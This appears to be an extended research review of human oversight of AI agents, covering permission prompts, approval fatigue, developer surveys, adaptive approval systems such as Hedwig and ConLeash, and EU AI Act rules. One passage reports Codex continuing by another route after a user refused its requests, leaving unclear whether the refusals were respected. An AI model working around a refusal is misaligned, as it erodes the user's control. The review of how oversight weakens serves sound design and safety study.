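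By late November, automated review was the default on every plan for people using an up-to-date version of Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor. But Anthropic says that sessions in organisations with its HIPAA configuration, named after the US health privacy law, start with manual approval unless someone chooses otherwise. Automated runs with no person present also start in manual mode, and the software refuses any action that needs approval unless the developer has arranged for it in advance. These defaults depend on the organisation and the setting, and are the same for novices and experts.

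Anthropic could use the change to test its explanation of the February figures. People who joined after August started with few prompts, so the company could check how often they interrupt in their first ten sessions. A rate near 9% would suggest that the earlier rise came mostly from having fewer prompts, while a rate near 5% would suggest that people learn to monitor through experience. The comparison would need to account for better models and for actions the automated reviewer blocks before a user can object.

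### Alerts in clinics and hospitals

Clinics have recorded how people respond to on-screen warnings for much longer, and they often have more information about the person responding. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, for example to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

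Accepting an alert means heeding it, so acceptance is more like refusing an agent's action than approving one. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders, while clinicians overall accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. The table shows the share of reminders accepted by clinicians on either side of the median for each measure.

| Measure | Clinicians below the median | Clinicians above the median |
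|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients seen per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |

After adjustment, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower chance that a clinician would accept any of them (95% interval 18% to 40%). Each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference. For agents, this suggests that repeated questions within a task may do more harm than a heavy workload.

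Ancker and colleagues found little sign that clinicians gradually stop responding to a new alert. Of six reminders introduced during the study, only the one for flu vaccination showed an early peak followed by a decline, and flu vaccination tails off anyway as patients get the vaccine elsewhere. However, six reminders are a small sample, and the clinicians had already seen thousands of others.

None of this proves that showing fewer reminders would make the same clinician heed more of them. Sicker patients trigger more reminders and also leave less time for each one, and the adjustment may not have fully removed that effect. Some support comes from a before-and-after study that Ancker and colleagues cite, in which pharmacists went from overriding 93% of alerts to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts.

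Clinicians may also have dismissed some of the New York reminders because they came at a bad time. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said that they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart for another purpose, which is when the New York reminders usually appeared.

Acceptance rates differed by type of clinician for drug warnings but not for reminders. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of drug warnings and physicians 0.2%, an adjusted ratio of 4.6 (1.7 to 12.1). Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may follow guidelines more closely, or may rely more on the software because they have less training in pharmacology. Nobody reviewed which warnings deserved attention, so the physicians may have been correctly ignoring false alarms or missing real dangers.

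### Finding expertise in the records

Work experience raises the same difficulty with coding agents. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* summarises Sarkar's study of developers using the coding tool Cursor. Developers with 6.6 more years of work experience accepted the agent's code at a 6% higher rate, after controls for role, sector and seniority. Cursor had expected the opposite, and suggests that experienced developers may direct the agent better, give it better-defined tasks, or feel more confident judging its code. Better direction and better-defined tasks would raise acceptance by improving the code, but if the developers are only more confident, they may or may not be right to accept more of it.

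Users can accept more of an agent's work even when that work is worse. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues studied, users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote virtually everything, compared with 56% when user and agent wrote the code together. Yet the code written almost entirely by the agent introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line as the jointly written code. Users may have checked it less carefully, or they may let agents write everything on the projects where they care least about security.

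The text of a session can indicate domain expertise better than years of experience can. Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and rate how well each user knew the subject. The ratings were based on how precise the user's directions were, what she asked Claude to verify, and whether she corrected Claude or Claude corrected her. An accountant who has never used Python can rate as an expert if she knows exactly which rules an accounting script has to enforce. Sessions rated as novice had success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for sessions rated intermediate or higher.

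Companies could use their own records to estimate users' domain expertise, at least for users who write enough. But using these ratings to test whether experts catch more bad actions would be partly circular, because users earn high ratings partly by correcting the agent. A company could avoid this by rating users on earlier sessions and counting their refusals in later ones. Someone would still have to work out which of the later actions the users should have refused.

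## What users say in interviews, surveys and public posts

Usage records show which actions people approved, but not why they approved them or which ones they wanted to be asked about. To learn that, researchers have to ask people or read what they post publicly. Users can usually say what they want, explain their reasons and name what they would never allow. They are less reliable about how closely they read earlier prompts, because someone who clicks through a prompt has little to remember, and they can't report bad commands they missed.

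### Where developers draw the line

The most detailed answers come from *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They turned the recurring answers into a survey, which 115 practitioners completed. Eight hadn't noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about those requests.

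| Answer about permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow an action that only reads | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow it in an isolated environment | 82.2% |
| More likely to allow it if its scope is clearly limited | 81.3% |
| Less likely to allow file deletion | 69.2% |
| Less likely to allow an action that doesn't fit the task | 67.3% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
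| Would never allow access to email or other personal information | 58.9% |
| Would never allow root access (full control of the machine) | 56.1% |
| Would never allow deletion | 23.4% |

Salerno and colleagues describe root access as one of the clear boundaries, but 44% of respondents didn't rule it out. A single rule for everyone would either overrule many of them by banning root access or alarm the majority by allowing it, which is a good reason to let people set this rule themselves.

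Most people are wary of letting an agent delete things, but few would forbid it. One interviewee asks the agent why it proposes to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it personally. This person relies on backups and version history to recover from mistakes. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether and how the user can undo an action, so that hard-to-reverse actions get stronger warnings.

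People don't always keep to the limits they state. In Yan's experiment, participants often approved kinds of actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take. Survey respondents aren't facing a deadline or trying to finish an installation when they answer. An engineer who sincerely says she would never grant root access might still grant it late in the day to get a broken build working.

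One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues propose letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out the whole approach. For example, "don't read my password file" would still let the agent look for the password elsewhere, while "don't do anything that needs my password" would not.

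### How carefully people say they read

Of the 107 respondents, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Some said they look for one detail, with 31.8% checking which file the request names and 25.2% focusing on the command or title.

On another question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. So at least 24 people said they pay close attention but did not say they read requests carefully. They may look only for a file name or the word "delete", which could be a sensible way to save effort, or they may be overstating how much attention they pay. Neither percentage measures how often users catch dangerous requests. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands, and we don't know how many of them would have called themselves careful.

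About a third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher because the figure is self-reported. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another, with three hours to deliver work, described generating the code, testing that it ran and shipping it without reading it.

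These reasons are useful because a usage record would show only the approvals. A person who approves the same request ten times may trust the agent, or may be tired or running late. Salerno and colleagues therefore argue that software shouldn't treat repeated approval as evidence that a user wants the same decision made automatically in future.

Many respondents say they save their attention for risky requests. Over three-quarters (76.6%) say they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, but it works only if the user can recognise the risk from the approval prompt.

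People's accounts of their own understanding are also hard to interpret. Among all 115 survey respondents, 73.0% believed they fully understood the agent's behaviour, while 62.6% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. At least 41 people must have given both answers, which can be consistent because a person may distrust an agent's reports because they know how it works. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves at length, described only partial understanding or none. The interviews and the survey used different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that the survey respondents were overconfident.

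### Before, during and after the agent's work

Developers also use other ways to control an agent besides answering prompts. Dhanorkar and colleagues (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed developers and identified four forms of oversight:

- A priori control means setting limits before handing over the task, through the agent's settings and written instructions.
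- Co-planning means working out the goal and requirements together with the agent.
- Real-time monitoring means following the agent while it works.
- Post hoc review means checking the work afterwards.

Standing rules are a form of a priori control, and plan approval can be the last step of co-planning. Interruption depends on real-time monitoring. Permission prompts don't have their own category. They are probably closest to monitoring, although a user can answer one without watching anything else the agent did.

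Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they felt they had little control over an agent's work even after setting limits in advance. Co-planning matters because an agent left entirely alone often fills gaps in its instructions wrongly, but it happens too early to deal with surprises that come up later.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set limits in advance. Many use more than one of these methods. In the same survey, 40.2% said they sometimes let the agent run with little active monitoring.

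*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) divides the supervision of coding agents into seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. The waiting stage matters for approval prompts because some developers spend it supervising other agents and some do something unrelated. A prompt that arrives then reaches someone who isn't thinking about the task, and she has to either remind herself what the agent was doing or approve without knowing.

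### What OpenClaw users object to

Complaints about badly timed questions also appear in public posts. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, studied Reddit posts about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. They found about 1.1 million posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that contained the agent's name or either of its two earlier names.

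A language model picked out 187,479 posts that described the writer's own experience. GPT-5 mini then labelled what each writer cared about, such as privacy or cost, which part of the agent that concern related to, and whether the writer's experience in that respect was good or bad. It also recorded any result the writer described, such as saved time. The main analysis covers the 73,093 posts with a complete set of usable labels.

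Six people checked the model's labels on 400 posts, and its accuracy ranged from 90% to 99% depending on the label. But the checkers could see the model's answers before giving their own, and the researchers had used the same 400 posts to develop the coding rules, so the labels on the other posts may be less accurate.

Ma and colleagues found that checks worked well for users when they came before or after a run (the work between the user's instruction and the result), but badly when they came during it. One user let the agent handle outreach but kept a single rule, "nothing sends without a human". Another complained that a Mac Mini kept requesting permission for things the user had already told the agent to do. A third ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and had to keep a browser window open to authorise each step.

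People in these posts disliked having to answer the same question twice, or being asked somewhere they couldn't see the question. Their complaints are not an argument against approval checkpoints, since the rule about sending creates one at the last moment before something leaves the user's control. Ma and colleagues also describe a user who was delighted with a live display of the agent's actions because it didn't require an answer.

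The evidence for this pattern comes from a close reading of 40 excerpts about seeing and controlling the agent's work, so it is much thinner than the total of 73,093 posts suggests. One researcher labelled the excerpts and discussed them with the team. Twenty came from posts about whether the task got done, and twenty from posts about how the writer felt. Users annoyed by an approval prompt are likely to appear in the second group, but users may never post about a prompt that simply prevented a mistake.

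OpenClaw users' posts were more often positive when they discussed approval gates or other points where a user can step in. Of these posts, 67.7% described a good experience of whatever the writer cared about, compared with 54.6% of posts overall.

The pattern also seems to conflict with the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, in which most people preferred midway checks. Whether the user is present while the agent works may explain the difference. Those participants sat in front of the agent with nothing else to do, and a midway check saved them from redoing work. OpenClaw users often said they gained time away from the task, and answering a question midway uses up some of that time.

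Ma and colleagues recommend that an approval should last as long as the user intended, and that questions should arrive through the chat app they already use. The first recommendation could go wrong if approvals never expire, which is Wang and colleagues' objection to saved approvals. An approval that expires when the task ends would spare the Mac Mini's owner the repeated questions without creating a permanent rule.

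### Saying less as the agent proves itself

Trust grows over time, so users might want fewer checks later. The nearest evidence is *What Are You Doing?* (Kirmayr, Wennmacher and colleagues, 2026), a study of a car's voice assistant that tested feedback, not approval. The 45 participants, recruited through one car company, each sat in a stationary mock-up of a car and gave the assistant tasks, such as finding a contact's address and planning a charging stop on the way.

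For half of the tasks, the assistant acknowledged the request and then said nothing until it had finished. For the other half, it announced its plan and intermediate results at five-second intervals. Both versions took equally long, but participants rated the talking version about 1.2 points faster on a seven-point scale and trusted it slightly more. They never had to approve or refuse an action.

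In interviews afterwards, most participants said that the assistant could say less once it had proved reliable and learned their routines. Some implied that it should return to fuller reports if it started making mistakes. One wanted it to remember earlier answers and ask fewer questions next time, which is closer to asking for fewer checkpoints.

Participants still wanted to be asked about some things once they trusted the assistant. They agreed that it should ask when a request was ambiguous, however reliable it had been. Most also wanted it to verify actions with serious consequences, such as contacting people and sending emails. Many were happy for it to choose between fast-food restaurants without asking. A user might therefore want her assistant to stop describing every step after a month but still check before it emails her boss.

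These were predictions about how people would feel. Kirmayr and colleagues ran sessions of about an hour with an assistant that followed a fixed script, so nobody used it long enough to tire of it or be let down by it. Drivers also have a reason to want short messages that may not apply to someone at a desk.

The developers who answered Salerno and colleagues had longer experience and gave a similar account. While 70.1% said that they oversee an agent more closely when the work is important or risky, only 31.8% said that they pay less attention after it has performed reliably several times. The real gap may be smaller, since it is easy to say that you are careful when it matters.

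### Who wants to be asked less

None of this shows whether novices and experts want checkpoints in different places. Salerno and colleagues asked survey respondents how many years they had worked in IT and how long they had used AI agents, but didn't break down the answers by either. They say they collected too little background information to compare people by tool, seniority, size of organisation or other factors.

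The two questions they did ask would allow a rough comparison, but they don't publish individual responses, so other researchers can't make it. The comparison would be very rough for inexperienced respondents, since about 11 had worked in IT for two years or less and about six had used agents for less than six months. A third of respondents say they have become less careful over time, but we can't tell whether long-term users say this more often than recent ones.

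*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites work by Huang and colleagues on experienced developers, who control agents mainly through prompting, plan approval and validation rather than by reading every line of code. The volume of code may be part of the reason. The same case study mentions a practitioner who went from producing a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 with agents. A novice with that much code to review would also need an alternative to reading every line, so the habits of experienced developers don't by themselves show that expertise changes what people want.

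In the car study, Kirmayr and colleagues found that age and familiarity with language models or voice assistants had no significant overall effect on participants' ratings. But the updates improved trust and user experience more for people who knew language models better. A designer who assumed that experienced users want to hear less might expect the opposite. The researchers tested several such relationships in a small sample, so this difference could be due to chance, and familiarity with language models in general is different from familiarity with this assistant.

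The OpenClaw posts can't settle the question either, because Ma and colleagues couldn't link posts to individual users. They do quote someone with no coding knowledge who wanted the agent to open programs, search the web and work autonomously. One post proves little, but people who can't judge an agent's actions may not want to be asked about them, and some may like agents mainly because they don't have to understand the steps.

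The clearest reported differences between groups come from a 2026 consumer survey by Okta, which sells identity and access-management products and benefits if businesses believe that customers want more control over agents. According to Help Net Security's *Most consumers aren’t ready to let AI agents shop unsupervised*, younger people and early adopters of technology were more willing to hand over decisions than older people and late adopters.

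Help Net Security doesn't report the sample size or any figures for these differences. The 2025 edition covered 6,750 consumers in nine countries, according to Biometric Update's *Okta warns of trust gaps as AI agent deployments grow*, so the new sample may also be large. But a large survey can detect differences too small to justify separate designs. Age and early adoption are also poor substitutes for the traits that affect a catch rate. For example, a retired travel agent may know airline fare rules far better than a 25-year-old who buys every new gadget.

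Okta also found that only 37% of North American consumers were ready to let AI make final decisions and act for them, or handle routine tasks and less important decisions. For most uses, willingness rose above 50% if people could approve or undo the action. That wording combines two designs, but only approval makes the agent wait. If undo would satisfy most of those consumers, a shop could replace the approval prompt with a day of free cancellation, provided customers check their orders within that time.

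## Systems that learn where each user wants to be asked

We can't tell from the surveys whether novices and experts want checkpoints in different places. A product could avoid that question by recording what each user approves, refuses and corrects, and learning from that record when to ask her. Researchers have built prototypes that do this, but they have tested the learning mostly on simulated users or on people's answers about imagined situations.

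### Hedwig

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that changes how often it stops based on how a developer has responded to it. The researchers first surveyed 21 engineers who used coding agents, 20 of whom had programmed for at least eight years. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected came up. Their most common worries were subtle bugs that slip past review (13 of 21) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). The survey included almost no novices, so it can't show how they differ from experts, but it does show that experienced engineers differ on when they want the agent to check in.

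Hedwig separates hard constraints from behavioural guidance. The software enforces a hard constraint, such as "never write to files under config/prod/", whatever the model decides. Behavioural guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, is text that Hedwig adds to the model's prompt when it seems relevant to the task, and the model might overlook it. When a developer enters a new rule, Hedwig shows her how it has classified the rule and asks her to confirm.

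When the agent proposes an action, Hedwig checks the hard constraints first. It then scores the action on 13 features, which include the size of the change, how much other code it could affect, whether it touches security, the model's confidence, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. The score comes from a logistic regression:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

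Each x is a feature, each w is the weight on that feature, and b is a constant. After each of the developer's decisions, the software adjusts the weights so that similar actions score higher if she approved and lower if she refused. Five approvals of edits to a minor helper file make questions about that file less likely, while three refusals on a file that other programs depend on make questions about it more likely. The developer can also withdraw trust from one topic without erasing the rest of her history.

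In the paper's walkthrough, Hedwig runs an action silently if it scores above 0.90 and stops for approval if it scores below 0.20. It runs anything in between and notifies the developer afterwards. If the score accurately estimates the chance that she would approve, Hedwig would run an action scoring 0.25 even though she would refuse it three times out of four. That may be acceptable for an edit she can easily reverse, but Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that Hedwig doesn't yet account for reversibility.

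The test of Hedwig used two invented developers. The cautious one refused changes to interfaces, data models and configuration, while the permissive one approved 19 of 20 actions. Hedwig learned from 20 decisions by each developer, replayed three times, and then did two small programming tasks that involved 11 file operations. A language model judged which operations each developer would want to check.

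| | Cautious developer | Permissive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Checks needed, according to the judge | 4 | 0 |
| Checks by Hedwig | 6, including all 4 needed | 4 |
| Checks by Claude Code with written instructions | 2, both needed | 0 |

Hedwig adapted, though it still stopped the permissive developer four times unnecessarily. The evaluation involved no real developers, and its comparison with Claude Code is weak because it omits that product's ordinary permission prompts and relies on a single run.

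The learned weights also look odd. The paper defines a positive shift in a weight as a push towards automatic approval, yet the weight on risky kinds of change rose after training on the cautious developer and fell after training on the permissive one. Either the paper has the sign the wrong way round, or there were too few decisions to separate the effects of features that tend to occur together. A developer who inspected those weights would struggle to tell what Hedwig had learned about her.

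### Predicting what data a person will share

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* uses answers from real people, though the situations were imagined. Its 203 US participants pretended to train a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about whether the assistant could share certain data with a certain tool, choosing "always", "never", or a yes or no for that occasion only.

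Participants' choices varied more by context than by group. They chose "always" for 56% of entertainment data but only 22% of financial data. Within travel, they chose it 44% of the time for a calendar and 18% for a cloud drive that held documents such as passport scans. Participants under 25 chose "always" 35.0% of the time, compared with 25.5% for those over 55. People who knew AI tools better chose "always" more often, and the most privacy-conscious people were more likely to choose "never".

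Privacy concerns about a subject didn't necessarily change people's choices. Participants who called travel a privacy concern chose "always" for 20% of travel data, compared with 36% for participants overall, but for finance both figures were about 22%.

The researchers then built a predictor with two parts. The first uses collaborative filtering, the technique behind many film recommendations, to predict a person's decisions from those of participants who gave similar answers in the past. The second is a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, which receives the person's age, gender, education, AI use, privacy attitudes and earlier decisions, along with the request itself and any confident predictions from the collaborative filtering. It outputs "allow" or "deny" with a confidence score.

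The predictor matched people's choices 85.1% of the time, but the researchers tested it only on "always" and "never" answers, leaving out every case in which a person wanted to be asked again. The result therefore shows how well the system can guess a settled yes or no, but not whether it can tell when someone wants a checkpoint.

Accuracy depended heavily on the person's own history.

| Earlier questions available | Accuracy | Share of unwanted sharing that the predictor allowed |
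|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% | 15.2% |

Of the 7,563 decisions in the test, 5,244 were "always", so a program that allowed everything would have scored 69.3%. Given only a person's traits, the predictor scored slightly lower, but it was much safer. It blocked about 69% of the sharing that people didn't want, while the simple program would have blocked none. A few of a person's past decisions helped the predictor more than a description of the person did.

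A cautious product could act only on the predictor's confident predictions and ask the user about everything else. Those predictions were right 94.4% of the time but covered only 25.9% of requests. The predictor was also most accurate where mistakes matter least. It got every decision about fitness goals right but only 59% of those about payment details, where it wrongly refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Users would then have to handle those payment details themselves.

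Accuracy here means agreement with the user, who may be wrong. When participants mistakenly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time, so a system that learned from those answers would learn to overshare.

### How much stated traits reveal

*PrivacySIM* tests how well language models can use a person's traits, without any decision history, to predict how that person answered questions about sharing data. It gives nine models descriptions of 1,000 people from five published surveys about AI and privacy, including 200 from the data-permissions study. The descriptions can cover demographics, experience with AI and privacy attitudes.

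The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, predicted 40.4% of answers correctly when given a person's experience and attitudes, and 36.3% when given no information about the person. Always picking the most common answer to each question would have scored 48.8%. That comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the researchers worked out the most common answers from the real responses, which the models were not given. The gap was wider on the agent-permission questions, where the model scored 42.7% and the most common answer scored 54.0%. These scores are lower than the 66.9% above partly because the models had to choose among four answers instead of two. When a designer has no history on a new user, a default based on what most people choose looks like a better starting point than a guess from the user's traits.

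People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict. For those who also had little concern about privacy, giving four leading models information about their traits raised average accuracy by only one percentage point, to 36.5%. For privacy-concerned people with moderate experience, it rose by 8.5 points, to 42.4%. The researchers suspect that the models predict enthusiastic AI users will share freely, when many of them are quite restrictive. Designers who relaxed a product's data prompts for its heaviest users would be making the same assumption.

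Attitudes alone were often less useful than experience alone. The researchers attribute this to the privacy paradox, the gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. I would be careful with that explanation, because these five surveys mostly record people's answers to questions rather than their behavior. One, for instance, asks how far people agree that a particular use of their ChatGPT data is appropriate. The results also don't cover domain expertise, which might or might not predict choices better.

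### Forty edits that nobody read

Past decisions predict where a user wants to be asked better than traits do, but they are less reliable when the user paid little attention to them. Suppose an agent asks the product manager to approve 40 file edits in one afternoon. He approves each within two seconds, without opening any of them. The system records 40 approvals and no refusals, infers that he doesn't want to be asked about file edits, and stops asking. The next morning, the agent changes the file that sets the shop's prices without anyone reviewing the edit.

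The record would look much the same if he had read every line. If 2% of edits are wrong, and a careful reviewer catches 60% of the wrong ones and never refuses a good one, she would approve all 40 edits about 62% of the time. Someone who never reads would approve them every time. Forty approvals in a row are therefore only 1.6 times as likely from a reviewer who never reads as from a careful one, so they are weak evidence of which kind he is.

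In the Hedwig test, the software inferred that a developer preferred fewer check-ins when their approval rate was 90% or more. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts overall, so the same rule would infer this preference for a typical user there, whether they approved out of trust, out of tiredness or because the agent was reliable. The test couldn't reveal that tiredness can be mistaken for a preference, because its invented developers followed fixed rules and never got tired.

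The mistake is also hard to correct, because once the prompts stop, the manager has no requests to refuse and the system gets little evidence that it was wrong. He can still interrupt the agent or complain afterwards, but only if he notices the damage.

Dropping the prompts may still be right. By the p × d × L rule, a review that catches nothing isn't worth even two seconds, and fewer prompts might leave him more attention for the rest. But the system is wrong to treat 40 unread edits as 40 safe ones. If he isn't reading them, an automated reviewer or a colleague should review them instead.

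### Guarding against tired approvals

The simplest protection is to exempt some actions from learning. A product could always ask before a permanent deletion, a payment or a change to a live system, however many similar requests the user has approved. Hedwig's hard constraints can do this, but only if the developer writes them. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own standing rules mostly chose "ask" and then often approved the overreach, so the product's maker should probably set the most important limits. Users can still approve these fixed prompts automatically, so it helps if the prompts are rare and look different from the rest.

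A system can also ask again from time to time. If it showed the manager one edit in every 20, and 2% of edits were wrong, he would see a wrong one about once in 1,000 edits. Asking again at that rate would catch very few errors. It is more useful for checking the preference the system has inferred, and for that the system should ask a direct question that he can answer without judging any code: "You approved 40 edits without opening them. Should an automated reviewer check these from now on?"

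The system could also give considered decisions more weight. Suppose that besides approving the 40 edits unread, the manager opened four others and refused two of them. His raw approval rate is 42 out of 44, or 95%. If an unread approval counts for a tenth of a considered decision, the rate falls to 75%, and the system would keep asking. The tenth is arbitrary, but his decisions on the four edits he opened are clearly better evidence of what he wants than his approvals of the 40 he didn't.

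Hedwig already records how carefully a developer reviews changes, so it could use something like this. Time spent is a poor measure of care, though. Specialists in the aneurysm study were faster than trainees, and the recorded time also includes any period when the user leaves a prompt open and walks away. A system could judge care better by whether the user opened the change, edited it or gave a reason.

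Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight, because preferences change over time. That would help when a user's trust in the agent has really changed, but at the end of a long day it would give the most weight to the decisions the user made when most tired.

### Limiting how far an approval reaches

A system can also limit the damage from approvals given without reading the request, even if it can't detect them. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, which is built for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Many products offer "allow once" or "always allow" for a whole tool. If a user always allows file search so that the agent can find a price list in her sales folder, the agent can later search her entire home directory without asking.

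ConLeash describes each action by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the action does, such as reading, writing or deleting. A saved approval covers a new action only if the new action is within its limits on all four:

source ≤ approved source, destination ≤ approved destination, sensitivity ≤ approved sensitivity, effects ≤ approved effects

Here "≤" means "no broader than". A file is narrower than its folder, and permission to read is narrower than permission to read and write. If the user approves reading in the sales folder, ConLeash lets the agent read other files there, but it asks again before the agent searches her home directory or deletes a price list. The user chooses how broad each saved approval should be.

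She can also write rules in ordinary language, such as never sending files outside the project to external recipients, and no approval overrides them. A language model translates the rules and classifies each action, then ordinary logic makes the decision. The translation can fail, as it did in the study for "don't touch my photos", which was too vague. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "allow for today", which would have been a simple way to stop old approvals from staying in force.

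In 50 recorded sessions from six developers, ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that went beyond an earlier approval, while Claude Code's automated review flagged six. The comparison is biased towards ConLeash, since its designers defined what counted as going beyond an approval, and many of those actions may have been harmless. As Li and colleagues say, automated review is meant to catch actions that are dangerous in themselves, whereas ConLeash is meant to catch those the user hasn't yet agreed to.

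Sixteen people then tried ConLeash in sessions of about an hour. Beforehand, only three said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they use "always allow" just to make prompts go away. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary prompts.

With ConLeash, participants chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of their decisions, compared with 13.3% with ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of actions through based on earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 participants preferred it. In three further tasks, it correctly enforced 45 of the 48 rules that participants wrote.

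The 13.3% is surprisingly low for people who say they click "always allow" to get rid of prompts. One of the researchers watched each session over a video call, which may have made people more careful than usual. Four of the six comparison tasks also included steps that went too far, such as emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. The paper reports which kinds of approval people chose, but not how often they refused those steps. ConLeash gives a tired user another chance to refuse, but she may well approve the step anyway.

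In the manager's case, a lasting approval for edits in one folder wouldn't have covered a price file in another folder. If the file was in the same folder, ConLeash would have stopped the edit only if it classified the file as sensitive or the manager had written a rule about it.

### How a system could learn a user's traits

Neither Hedwig nor ConLeash requires information about whether the user is an expert. A product designed to send database commands for approval only to people who can judge them would need that information, and each way of getting it has its own errors.

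The product could ask users to describe themselves. People know best how much they mind a leaked passport number, so self-description works fairly well for preferences, even if it predicts individual choices badly. It works less well for competence. In He and colleagues' experiment, self-rated familiarity with AI had almost no relation to correct results. People also have a reason to exaggerate if calling themselves experts gets them fewer prompts, and someone else using their account could make the same claim. Developers also have to decide how a model should treat claimed credentials.

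Length of use is easy to collect and hard to fake quickly. But it measures familiarity with the system, which the product manager has and the database engineer lacks. A new or shared account would distort even that measurement.

Observed corrections are better evidence of whether a user can catch mistakes, because spotting one takes some knowledge, but they are rare. If 2% of actions are wrong and the engineer catches 60% of them, she has a 30% chance of catching none in her first 100 prompts. As the agent makes fewer mistakes, the system needs more prompts to recognise her skill. A system that counts every correction will also overrate users who object to harmless matters of style or confidently correct things that were right.

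A short test can measure the catch rate directly. Suppose a product shows a user five dangerous commands, mixed with harmless ones so that refusing everything doesn't help, and requires her to catch three. Someone who catches 60% of dangerous commands would pass about 68% of the time, and someone who catches 10% would pass less than 1% of the time. The test would fail about a third of the good reviewers but pass almost no bad ones, which is the safer kind of error if failing only means that a colleague also looks. However, people concentrate during tests, so the result would show what the user can catch when she is attentive rather than what she catches when she is tired. She might also do well on database commands and badly on network settings, and users are unlikely to want a separate test for each subject.

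### The costs of profiling users

All of this requires a company to keep potentially sensitive records about its users. One of the tools in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* is a pregnancy app. A list of a person's decisions about that app could reveal what she wanted to keep private, even if she answered "never" each time. Hedwig takes a more modest approach. It stores its learned weights separately for each code project and lets the developer inspect the resulting thresholds, but it has to learn the developer's habits again in the next project.

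A profile can also be unfair to people who don't resemble their group. The gap between younger and older participants was under ten percentage points, and in both groups fewer than half the answers were "always". If a system gave a 60-year-old more prompts because of her age, it would often be wrong about her, and she might never find out why her assistant was slow.

Prediction accuracy also varies across users. The data-permission predictor averaged 97.6% accuracy for the fifth of participants whose choices it matched best and 69.7% for the fifth it matched worst. Sorting people by accuracy guarantees some gap, but the worst-matched group also tended to have preferences that varied more from one subject to another. Someone may reasonably share information about her home freely but guard her finances closely, and a system that learns from her past choices may serve her badly as a result.

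The label a system gives a user can affect her career. A developer labelled a novice gets more approval prompts, finishes less work and has fewer chances to show that she can review on her own. Her employer might also read the label as a performance rating. A colleague labelled an expert gets fewer prompts and probably more of the blame when an error is missed.

Letting users see and correct their labels would help fix honest mistakes. But if anyone can change "novice" to "expert" in the settings, the label again reflects only how users describe themselves.

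## What laws and developers' rules tie to competence and stakes

If an AI agent pauses for approval based only on what could go wrong, it doesn't need to label its users. But a competent person still has to respond when it pauses. European law makes organisations responsible for finding that person, at least where an AI system could seriously affect people's lives.

### When the EU AI Act applies

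The EU AI Act sets its strictest rules, short of bans, for "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams and rating people's credit. An agent that screens job applicants would count as high-risk, but one that books a trip is unlikely to.

A company can take on a developer's duties without training a model. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a company can become a system's "provider" by building an agent to sift CVs or manage performance. A provider is generally whoever develops a system or has it developed, while a "deployer" is an organisation that uses it.

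Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026. Under the draft, human involvement doesn't take a system out of the high-risk class, and agents that work together towards a high-risk purpose count as one system. So an employer that uses AI to screen job applicants couldn't escape the rules by having a recruiter approve every rejection or by splitting the screening among several agents.

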